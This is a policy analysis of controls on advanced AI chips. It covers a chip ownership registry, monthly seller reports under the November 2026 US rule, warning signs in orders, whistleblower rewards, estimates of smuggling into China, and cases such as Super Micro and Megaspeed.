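If neither the company nor its suppliers can explain why 0.4% of the company's chips are missing, the authority has to decide how far to pursue the loss. For chips that fail an inspection, Fist and Grunewald suggest investigating the owner and any previous owners, visiting the owner's premises and perhaps temporarily barring the owner from buying more. If every holder lost the same share, about 80,000 of the roughly 20 million chips shipped by the end of 2025 would be missing. The registrar should therefore add up unexplained losses across all holders, and across companies with the same owner, before dismissing any of them as small.

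Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation. Operators of nuclear plants keep a running account of their uranium and plutonium, measure what they have at intervals and call the difference "material unaccounted for". Some difference is normal, because nobody can measure powders and liquids exactly. Chips are easier to account for in this respect, because they are separate objects and a careful count should be exact. But they are also small, easy to carry and far more numerous than nuclear facilities.

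Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) supplements these accounts with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. Belfield reports that most assessments of the agency find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and monitoring for violations, although at least one critic calls its model a failure. These assessments cover the whole system, so they don't show that accounts would work without inspections. The agency's history also suggests that a register can start small. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it extended them over time.

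### Entering chips already sold

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building rule enforcement into AI chips, suggests a census of chips sold before the register opens, based on chip makers' records and any existing government registers.

A registrar could begin by asking each maker for the serial number and first buyer of every chip it has shipped. Each buyer would then declare which of these chips it still has and who bought the rest, and the registrar would ask the next holder the same questions. If a holder's declaration matches the maker's list, the registrar can open a record marked as declared but not yet inspected. The holder of an H100 could also prove possession by having the chip sign a message. A declared serial number that no maker recognises may be a typing error or a counterfeit.

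Chips that a maker has shipped but nobody has declared need the most attention. Some will have been scrapped years ago, and others will belong to owners who haven't heard of the register. It would make sense to start with the largest orders, where a missing batch matters most, and to let owners declare late without a penalty for a few months.

The census would probably take longer than setting up the register. Scher and Thiergart think a register of owners and locations is highly feasible and could be ready in less than a year. Ansari is slightly more cautious and expects engineering work but no fundamental research. The draft treaty would give countries 120 days to find and list every cluster above its threshold and move it to a declared site, which seems very fast for chips that may have had several owners. *International Security Applications* concedes that complete coverage would be difficult,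 partly because a government could press its companies to falsify records.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia's planned law would create part of such a register. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres would have to disclose their location, their operator and the number of GPUs they import. He wants to ensure that chips under US restrictions stay in Malaysia, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* adds that operators would also have to disclose their power consumption and name their hyperscale customers (the largest cloud companies). The government has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 are operating.

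Johari later said that only GPUs subject to US export controls would count. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the Digital Ministry is drafting the bill and expects to bring it to Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it. Malaysia has regulated the export and transit of advanced American AI chips since July 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb* (2026), but that didn't give the trade ministry a list of the chips in the country.

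The planned disclosures may not provide one either. Johari has not said whether operators must report chip models and serial numbers, or whether anyone will inspect the chips. A data centre that imported 2,000 GPUs and quietly sent 500 abroad could truthfully disclose imports of 2,000. Without the chip models, the ministry couldn't work out how much computing power the chips represent. And because the scope follows US export controls, a change to those controls could add chips to the Malaysian list or remove them, and Huawei's chips would presumably stay off it.

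Malaysia's current investigation shows why serial numbers would help. When he announced the plan, Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs legally and then shipped them abroad. Six days later he said that he had seen no documents to prove it. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that officials would have to check customs records and shipping manifests to find out who had exported what. With a full register, they could start from a list of specific chips and visit the places where each one should be.

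The alleged exporters were tenants, however, and the plan puts the duty to report on data-centre operators. A colocation operator may know little about its tenants' servers. Requiring the owner of the chips to report as well would close this gap.

### Trade secrets, theft and cost

Many Malaysian operators have promised their clients confidentiality, and the trade ministry says it doesn't yet have details of their customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that the first priority should be a secure, confidential way to report, so authorities can identify the affected sites without exposing commercially sensitive information. A legal duty to report would also help, because confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires.

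Companies have good reason to worry about what competitors could learn from a public register. Outsiders can already estimate the largest companies' holdings, but usually only to within a factor of about two. Exact numbers, addresses and dates would show how fast a company was expanding and where. Advocates of a public register reply that openness makes chips harder to hide and lets researchers find errors. Publishing national totals, and perhaps ranges for the largest holders, would keep some of these benefits without disclosing individual sites.

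The registrar's database would still be worth stealing. Sastry and colleagues warn that reports of how companies use their compute would be a "uniquely attractive target" for commercial and state espionage, and that staff who move between the regulator and the companies could take valuable knowledge with them. A chip register is less revealing because it contains nothing about the models that people train, which is a good reason to keep the two sets of data in separate systems. Forgers could print serial numbers from a stolen register on replica chips, but they couldn't use it to fake a chip's signature, because it would contain only public keys.

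An intruder who altered the register could do more harm, for example by marking smuggled chips as destroyed. The registrar can guard against this by recording every change on a new line instead of overwriting the old one, and by keeping a copy at another institution. Some proposals would use a blockchain for the same purpose. A blockchain would make later tampering easy to detect, but it wouldn't stop an owner from entering a false address.

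The usual response to concerns about private individuals is to leave them out of the register. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a register could exempt small consumers and concentrate on large operators. They add that governments already track many transactions, such as cash payments of more than $10,000, which American businesses must report. The Chip Security Act is a US bill that would let the Commerce Department verify the location and ownership of exported chips. Its supporters answer industry critics in much the same way, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft covers data-centre chips and explicitly excludes consumer hardware.

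The cost to the government looks small. Fist and Grunewald estimate that BIS could set up a register and run a trial of inspections for less than $1 million with its existing inspectors. A full programme would cost $10 million to $12 million a year, nearly all of it for checking chips. Of this, $9.9 million would pay for 33 staff, 30 of them in offices around the world, at $300,000 each including overheads. With 10 million exported chips to cover, the programme would cost about $1.20 per chip each year.

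These are the proposers' own estimates from 2023, and they don't include the time companies would spend on reports. Reporting shouldn't take a large cloud company much time, because it already has to know which chips it owns and which have failed. A small reseller with no inventory system would find it harder, and the registrar may have to provide simple software for such firms to keep their entries correct.

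## Reports from manufacturers, sellers and resellers

A register depends on sellers for most of its first entries. Only a few companies sell chips at the top of the supply chain, and they already keep most of the necessary records for their own purposes. Nvidia, for example, needs invoices to get paid and shipping records to prove delivery. It may also learn where part of an order ended up when a customer returns a faulty chip under warranty. An authority with a copy of Nvidia's sales ledger would know the first buyer of about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power.

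American export rules already depend on sellers knowing roughly where their customers use their chips. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), a company that wants to sell certain chips to China must keep its shipments of the product to China and Macau to at most 50% of what it ships for use in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) similarly requires foundries to report on their business with newer chip designers that the bureau has not yet approved.

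### How much each seller knows

Sellers know less about a chip with every sale, because each of them deals mainly with its own customer.

| Seller | Usually knows | Often doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Each chip's serial number and first buyer | The data centre, if the first buyer is a server maker |
| Server maker | Which chips are in which server | The final user, if a distributor placed the order |
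| Distributor | The reseller and the delivery address | The reseller's customers |
| Reseller | Who paid and where the servers went | Who controls the buyer, and whether it will sell them on |
| Second-hand dealer | The last owner and the next one | Earlier owners, and whether the chips left their first country legally |

Small reporting errors also add up. If a chip changes hands four times and each seller has a 95% chance of reporting its sale correctly, the chance of a complete history is about 81% (0.95⁴). If each seller has only an 80% chance, it falls to 41%. In practice, the errors will cluster at the lower end of the chain, where firms are small and numerous and where smugglers prefer to buy.

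The second-hand market is the hardest to cover. A company that replaces its H100s with newer chips may sell thousands of them through a broker, and a liquidator may auction a bankrupt neocloud's servers without knowing that export rules apply. An authority could require reports from anyone who resells more than, say, eight chips in a year. But it would learn about many of these sellers only if the previous owner had named them as buyers.

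### What sellers can be asked to report

The simplest duty is to report every sale. This requires no judgement, so a seller can automate it. It also lets an analyst look for patterns that no single seller could see. For example, five resellers might each sell 200 chips to a different company at the same address. None of them would have reason to worry about an order of that size, but the authority would see 1,000 chips going to one address.

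Requiring sellers to report suspicious orders can stop a shipment before it leaves. It also captures details that sales records leave out, such as a buyer who couldn't explain what the servers were for. But its value depends on the seller's judgement and honesty. American export rules generally don't require such reports. A seller who can't resolve its doubts must refuse the order or apply for a licence, but it doesn't have to tell BIS about an order it has refused, and the same buyer can try another seller the next day.

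The remaining option is to require sellers to report when they discover that a chip has been diverted, for example because a customer in the wrong country asks for a repair. The Chip Security Act would require this. These reports come too late to prevent the diversion, but they can identify a reseller involved before it receives its next delivery.

### The monthly report on sales to five countries

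The United States introduced a routine report for some exports of AI chips in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also restricts renting computing power to Chinese companies. Its text uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where older rules use "artificial intelligence".

Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS chose these countries because it sees an unacceptable risk that chips sent there will be diverted, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. The requirement covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. It applies to the chips, to computers and other products containing them, and to the associated software and technology (Holland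 & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

BIS decides each application separately. According to National Law Review (2026), it considers the effect on American security, how well the country's own export controls work and how far its government cooperates on enforcement. Governments therefore have some reason to police the trade themselves. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

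Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need the licence. A Malaysian neocloud that orders H100s needs one, as does the Singapore branch of a German company, but Microsoft's Malaysian subsidiary doesn't. The exemption holds only if the seller reports the transaction to BIS every month under a new section of the export regulations, 743.10. American companies are probably exempt because the US government can question and punish their parents at home. But their chips are in the same risky places as everyone else's, and without a licence application BIS would have no advance notice of them. The report replaces some of the information an application would have contained.

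The exporter, reexporter or transferor must file the reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the buyer doesn't file anything unless it sells the chips on. Reports are due by the first business day of the following month, so a company has one day to report servers it sells on 30 November but until 4 January to report those it sells on 1 December. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the exemption as conditional on the reports, so a seller that misses the deadline may have made an unlicensed export.

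An older reporting requirement in the same part of the regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 743*, is much looser. Companies report certain exports covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among more than 40 countries on arms and dual-use goods, but only twice a year and without including reexports. Leaving out reexports would omit much of the trade in AI chips, because many servers reach their users from a third country.

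### An invented report and what it reveals

National Law Review lists the information a report must contain. The entries below are invented and describe a Texan server maker's sale to the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company.

| Required information | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parties to the transaction | Larkfield Servers (seller), Alder Cloud Malaysia (buyer) |
| Their ultimate parents | Larkfield Holdings, Texas; Alder Cloud, Virginia |
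| Ultimate destination | Johor, Malaysia |
| Additional end users | None |
| Export classification, to the paragraph | 4A090.a, the code for computers containing advanced AI chips |
| Product name and SKU (the seller's stock code) | Larkfield L8 server, L8-H100 |
| TPP | 126,592 per server |
| Quantity | 250 |
| Transaction date | 4 January 2027 |

Larkfield would have to file this by 1 February. An analyst could first work out the size of the order:

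250 × 126,592 = 31,648,000 TPP, or 2,000 H100s

That is more than two and a half times the 12 million TPP above which renting computing power to a Chinese company can require a licence, so Alder's customers would be worth checking. At about 1,200 watts per chip, the servers would need roughly 2.4 megawatts. If Alder's only building in Johor had a 1-megawatt connection, the analyst would have good reason to telephone. The analyst can also use the parents' names to add up everything that Alder's subsidiaries have bought in the five countries and see which sellers they bought it from.

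The report doesn't show whether anyone has installed the servers or who is renting them. It also has no field for serial numbers. If a Larkfield L8 turned up in Shenzhen, the analyst could list the companies that had bought that model but would have to ask Larkfield which of them had bought that machine. Larkfield surely has the serial numbers, and adding them would take little effort and make the report far more useful to a register.

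Later events are harder still to follow. Suppose Alder sold 50 of the servers to a Malaysian company. Alder would need a licence because the buyer isn't American. If it sold them secretly, no report would reach BIS, just as if Alder had kept all 250. The analyst would need an inspection or a signal from the chips to tell the difference.

The reports also cover only a small part of world trade. Sales to other buyers in the five countries appear in licence applications instead, and ordinary sales to Germany or Japan appear in neither. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the American subsidiary's exemption doesn't displace other export controls. A seller who knows that an American-owned data centre will serve a large Chinese customer may still need a licence.

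### Warning signs in chip orders

BIS has published lists of "red flags" that should make a seller stop and ask questions. Its general list is much older than the controls on AI chips, and includes these signs:

- The buyer won't explain what the product is for, or is evasive about whether it will be exported again.
- The product doesn't suit the buyer's business. The example BIS gives is an order for sophisticated computers from a small bakery.
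- The buyer has little business background, or doesn't know how the product performs but wants it anyway.
- The buyer offers cash for something so expensive that most customers would finance it.
- The buyer declines the usual installation, training or maintenance.
- Delivery dates are vague, the shipping route is strange, or the final destination is a freight company.

Guidance from May 2025 added warning signs specific to AI chips. One is a customer that received no such chips before October 2022, when the controls on China began. Another is a data centre that can't show it has the power, cooling and space for its order. The November 2026 rule adds a data centre that cannot or will not provide enough information about how it checks its own customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises that, in that case, BIS will presume the seller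 knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the matter before shipping.

A missing power connection is one of the better signs, because it is hard to explain away and a seller can check it. Other signs are weaker because they also fit many honest neoclouds, which are only a few years old, bought nothing before 2022 and have placed very large orders since. A front company can also avoid some of the signs by hiring a lawyer, building a website and accepting a maintenance contract.

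This is worse because few orders come from smugglers. Suppose sellers receive 1,000 orders in a year and 20 come from smugglers. If the warning signs catch 16 of the 20 but also flag 10% of the legitimate orders, sellers will report 114 orders, of which 14% are real cases. Now suppose sellers fear fines and, to be safe, report half of the legitimate orders. Even if they also catch every smuggler, investigators will get 510 reports, and fewer than 4% will be real cases.

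### Rewards for people who report smuggling

Company reports are of little use when the company itself is involved in the smuggling. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill by the Republican senator Mike Rounds and the Democrat Mark Warner, would give whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines collected if their original information led to a successful enforcement case. If BIS collected $20 million from a server maker, an employee who had reported it could receive $2 million to $6 million.

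Under the bill described in Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, BIS would have 120 days after the bill became law to open a secure website for reports. It would have to begin a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days and update the whistleblower every 30 days during the investigation. The fines would go into a fund for the programme. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff who lawfully reported a violation. Federal employees would get nothing for information they reported as part of their job, and people on terrorism or sanctions lists would be ineligible.

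The Senate has passed the bill, but it still needs the approval of the House of Representatives and the president's signature to become law. It could also pass as part of the annual defence bill, to which senators have attached several chip measures. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) names three in the Senate's version in November 2026: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The whistleblower bill is not one of them. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the whistleblower bill's sponsors may have to reintroduce it.

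Rewards suit this kind of crime because moving a few hundred servers takes warehouse staff, drivers and accountants, any of whom may know enough to start a case. But the size of a reward depends on what BIS collects, and a shell company with an empty bank account can't pay a fine. The bill would therefore give an employee of a large American seller a much stronger incentive than it would give a clerk at a front company in Kuala Lumpur, who would also get little practical protection from American employment law.

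The programme resembles one at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which also pays 10% to 30%. That agency received more than 18,000 tips in its 2023 financial year and paid rewards to 68 people. These figures suggest that BIS would have many tips to sort through, though they don't give a success rate because rewards usually relate to tips from earlier years. A small agency could spend much of its time deciding which tips were credible enough to start the 60-day period.

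### Lessons from banks and drug chemicals

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. The Treasury also runs the best-known US system of suspicion reports. Banks must report transactions that may involve money laundering to its financial crimes office, FinCEN, which received about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 financial year.

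Investigators directly follow up few of the suspicion reports that banks file. In *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 institutions that had filed more than 640,000 such reports in a year. At the median bank, law enforcement asked about roughly 4% of them. The Institute wants lighter duties for its members, and the figure understates the value of the reports, because an investigator may find one useful years later when searching for a name. Still, it is hard to believe that the banks thought every transaction they reported was suspicious.

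The economist Előd Takáts explained this behaviour in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007). A bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal, but almost nothing for an unnecessary report. As fines rise, the bank reports weaker and weaker suspicions, until the authority can no longer tell which ones the bank took seriously. Takáts suggested lower fines and a small fee for each report. For chips, it might be enough if sellers had to explain in a sentence why an order looked wrong and were told which of their reports proved useful.

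Drug precursors, the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, are a closer comparison because they are physical goods with legal uses. American sellers must report extraordinarily large orders and orders with unusual methods of payment or delivery. The evidence on what controls can achieve is mixed. Dobkin and Nicosia, in *The War on Drugs* (2009), studied what happened after the US government shut down two suppliers in 1995 that had provided more than half of the precursors for methamphetamine. The drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. But the price returned to normal within four months, and purity and hospital admissions had largely returned to their earlier levels within 18 months.

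Advanced chips should be harder to replace than these chemicals, because few other companies can make them. Still, the case shows that an authority can achieve a lot at first by finding the right two sellers, but that buyers quickly look for others.

Buyers also split their purchases to stay under a reporting threshold. Many American states track pharmacy sales of a cold medicine that contains a methamphetamine ingredient and block customers who buy too much. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2013 that tracking had not reduced the number of drug laboratories, partly because their operators recruited groups of people who each bought a small amount. A chip smuggler could similarly split an order among ten shell companies. This is a good reason to report every sale and name the buyer's ultimate parent company, although a smuggler can also lie about who owns a company.

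Authorities sometimes fail to use the reports they have. The US Drug Enforcement Administration requires makers and distributors of opioid painkillers to report suspicious orders. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the agency's central database contained reports from only eight of about 1,400 companies, mainly because the others had sent theirs to local offices. With the reports scattered like this, an analyst couldn't have noticed a pharmacy that spread its orders among several distributors. Chip reports would need to go to one office in one format, and that office would need staff to compare them.

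### Industry's objections

Companies object most often to the amount of work. Holland & Knight, a law firm that advises them, calls the November rule as a whole a significant new compliance burden across the supply chain. The monthly report requires little information that isn't on an invoice. The main exception is ownership, since a seller may need days to find out who ultimately controls a new customer, but the seller has to do that anyway to know whether the customer needs a licence. Complaints about the deadline are fairer, and BIS could allow ten days after the end of the month without losing much.

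Sellers also argue that they can't be held responsible for what happens to a chip after they sell it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that existing contracts for computing power may not give suppliers the information they now need about their customers' customers. A reporting duty can allow for this by covering only what each company knows or could reasonably find out, and by requiring the next holder to report the next sale. The November rule is stricter in places, as it requires sellers who ship without a licence to tell the recipient in writing that some later changes of use will need permission. The recipient then at least can't claim not to have known.

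Like chip owners, sellers worry about confidentiality, because a list of orders would also reveal their customers. BIS already handles such information in licence applications, so the monthly reports add to an existing risk. But the reports collect many months of sales in one place, which is a reason to limit how many officials can search them.

The objection that careful sellers will lose business to careless ones has the least convincing answer. If one distributor asks for proof of a power connection and another doesn't, a dishonest buyer will choose the second, and so may an honest buyer who is short of time. Applying the same rules to all sellers helps only if someone checks that they follow them. BIS could do this cheaply by comparing a distributor's reported sales with its suppliers' reported sales to it, but the current monthly report covers too few transactions. The public can comment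 on the rule until 19 January 2027.

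## Hardware that can be moved: the evidence on diversion

A seller's report records where a server was supposed to go, but the buyer can still move it the following week. AI chips are easy to move because they are worth so much for their weight.

| Product | AI chips | Weight | Approximate price | Price per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 card | 1 | 1.2 kg | $30,000 | $25,000 |
| Eight-chip H100 server | 8 | 130 kg | $227,000 | $1,700 |
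| GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 | 1,360 kg | $3 million | $2,200 |

The server price is the average for an order of 750 servers in a criminal case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026) puts the order at about $170 million. The average is only a rough guide, because 150 of the servers contained no controlled chips. For comparison, a 1.5-kilogram laptop priced at $1,500 costs $1,000 per kilogram.

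A card is about 27 centimetres long, and a traveller could carry several in a suitcase. A server is too heavy for that but is still ordinary freight. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, describe a Chinese company's $120 million order for 2,400 H100s. In eight-chip servers, that order would be 300 machines weighing 39 tonnes in total, or a few lorry-loads. Chinese retailers advertise banned Nvidia chips in servers built by Chinese companies, which suggests that smugglers move some chips across the border without servers.

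Chips are harder to track when there are many legitimate sellers, because a smuggler needs only one careless seller. According to Grunewald and Fist, setting up a shell company takes hours or days and a few thousand dollars, while exposing one can take years. In 2025 BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certifying distributors, which would at least reduce the number of places smugglers can buy chips.

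### Are full racks harder to divert?

Nvidia increasingly sells its best chips in complete racks. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, and argued that a system weighing nearly two tons was easy to keep track of. (The usual figure for the 72-chip rack is nearer 1.4 tonnes.)

Weight is probably the weaker part of this argument. Factories export heavier machines every day, and a rack is light for its computing power. Its 72 chips are equivalent to about 180 H100s, so it weighs less than 8 kilograms per H100-equivalent, compared with about 16 for the H100 server. A smuggler could also ship its 18 trays of four chips separately, although reassembling the rack takes skill.

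Installation is a more serious obstacle. A rack draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, which many older data centres don't have. A small dealer can sell eight-chip servers to almost anyone, but only a well-equipped site can run a rack, and its engineers may need the maker's help. Racks should therefore hinder small smugglers much more than an organised group that uses a real data centre as cover.

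Nvidia also still sells its Blackwell chips in eight-chip servers, so smugglers can move them without moving whole racks. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) assumes that B200s, a Blackwell model, made up half of the chips in the largest American smuggling case and 80% of those missing in the Megaspeed affair. The Financial Times found in 2025 that the B200 was the most popular and most widely available model on China's black market. That finding shows that smugglers obtained the newest chips, but not that they moved whole racks.

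### How many chips have reached China

The best-known estimate, by Grunewald and Fist for the think tank CNAS, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. In their earlier CNAS paper, from October 2023, they had expected only hundreds that year, or at most a few thousand.

Their main method was to multiply the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 sellers and contacted 25 of them, so the model allows for between 38 and 150. It assumes that each sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or roughly 200 to 12,000 a year. Taking a rough middle of each range gives a result close to their median:

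75 sellers × 1,600 chips = 120,000 chips

The news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected implied an average of only about 200 chips per seller a year, or 15,000 chips for 75 sellers. They used a much higher upper limit because reporters had found single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips and had probably missed the more professional smugglers. That judgement is reasonable, but it accounts for most of the estimate.

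The model includes a second route, in which a cloud company in South or Southeast Asia buys 10,000 to 100,000 chips in a year and sends at least 40% of them to China. Grunewald and Fist thought there was a 20% chance that smugglers had used both routes in 2024. A computer then drew random values from all these ranges many times to produce the overall distribution.

As a partial check, they searched three Chinese websites and found 57 offers of banned servers and 75 of banned cards. Sellers who stated their stock reported an average of about 1,200 chips in servers or 400 on cards. If every offer matched these averages, the total would be about 98,000 chips. The search is good evidence that a market existed but weak evidence of its size, because some offers were probably fake, several sellers may have advertised the same stock, and the largest deals probably never appeared online.

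The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that over $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months, after the United States restricted sales of the H20 to China. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. One seller reportedly accounted for almost $400 million. The $1 billion figure covers sales inside China, so it doesn't show how the chips left their legal owners. Multiplying it by four to get a yearly total would be a mistake, because the H20 restriction had increased demand.

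Epoch AI's later estimate, which covers the period to the end of 2025, has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's AI compute. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing abroad, and it separately estimated sales inside China with a version of the CNAS method.

The publicly alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure to account for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists had found about 25% of the smuggled chips, but that the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. This assumption is based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. Two cases, Super Micro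 and Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of the alleged total. If none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, that total would fall by about 39%.

| Estimate | Period | Amount | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Financial Times | About three months of 2025 | Over $1 billion | Not applicable |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
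| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates broadly agree, but they are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used the CNAS ranges for part of its model. An error in the number of chips per seller would affect all three. None of them covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

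Prices may be a better guide than quantities to whether enforcement is working. Researchers can observe them more easily, and the gap between black-market and legal prices should grow if smuggling becomes riskier. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. Epoch AI thinks black-market prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's.

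### What went wrong in the criminal cases

The largest American case became public in March 2026. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors accuse a co-founder of an American server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker of conspiring to send servers to China without a licence. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers on the defendants' instructions in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth of these servers allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

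The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the unnamed manufacturer is widely believed to be Super Micro, which is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges. Chang, the Taiwan manager, was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Sun admitted his own part, but his plea doesn't establish that the other two are guilty or that all $2.5 billion of servers went to China.

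If the allegations are true, several records were false. The order documents named the Southeast Asian company as the final user, and the manufacturer approved the sales on that basis. When the manufacturer's auditors visited a warehouse in August 2025, the defendants allegedly showed them replicas with no working parts. Prosecutors say some of these replicas were later used to try to deceive Commerce Department inspectors.

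According to the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, the buyer "did not have the capacity to store or use" so many servers. Another check, asking the buyer for proof of a power connection, might have revealed this before the first large delivery.

In another case, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and hid their destination. Prosecutors also charged two other men, who had not been convicted when the department announced the case.

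The $160 million total includes attempted exports, so it is useful for judging how much the smugglers tried to export, but not for estimating how many chips China has. At $30,000 each, $160 million would buy more than 5,000 chips, but Epoch AI counts only 1,776 as having reached China, based on the plea agreement.

A check stopped the order for 750 servers. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that three people placed it in October 2023 in the name of a Thai company, and that one of them signed a certificate stating that the servers were not for China. The seller became suspicious when a man from a Chinese company joined an email discussion and nobody from the Thai company did. The chip maker then tried and failed to verify the user in Thailand, and the sale fell through.

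A dishonest buyer could sign the certificate, so requiring one was no obstacle. Two months after the failed verification, one of the three allegedly approached the same seller for another 500 servers in the name of a different Thai company. That order was not completed either. Prosecutors announced charges in March 2026, more than two years after the chip maker's check, and the allegations remain unproven.

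Smaller orders can get through even when the buyer looks odd. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never sold any property, helped send 400 A100s to China. The buyer's name was a warning sign, but prosecutors also accuse the supplier of taking part, so it would not have deterred him. Law enforcement stopped two later shipments.

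### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips soon after it was founded, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* (2025). The newspaper traced Megaspeed to an offshore unit set up in 2023 by 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, and raised the possibility that Megaspeed had sent some of the chips to China or let Chinese companies use them. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China.

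These are two different allegations, and the evidence for them is different too.

The suspicion that chips went to China rests mainly on a gap between two counts. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports. Some could have been in storage, on their way to a site or at places that Nvidia didn't visit, so the gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

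The allegation of remote use concerns Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The New York Times reported in November 2026 that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). The Malaysian company YTL owns the building.

A chip in Johor can serve a user in China almost as well as a chip in Shanghai can. The customer uploads its software and training data, trains a model on the chips, and downloads the result. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored as an 8-bit number, takes up about a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer in less than 15 minutes. Customs checks, chip registers and physical inspections would not detect this use, because the chip stays where it is registered.

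Whether the user is "unauthorised" depends on the rules at the time. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that US controls generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips outside China. BIS did not restrict this until November, so some of the alleged use may have been legal.

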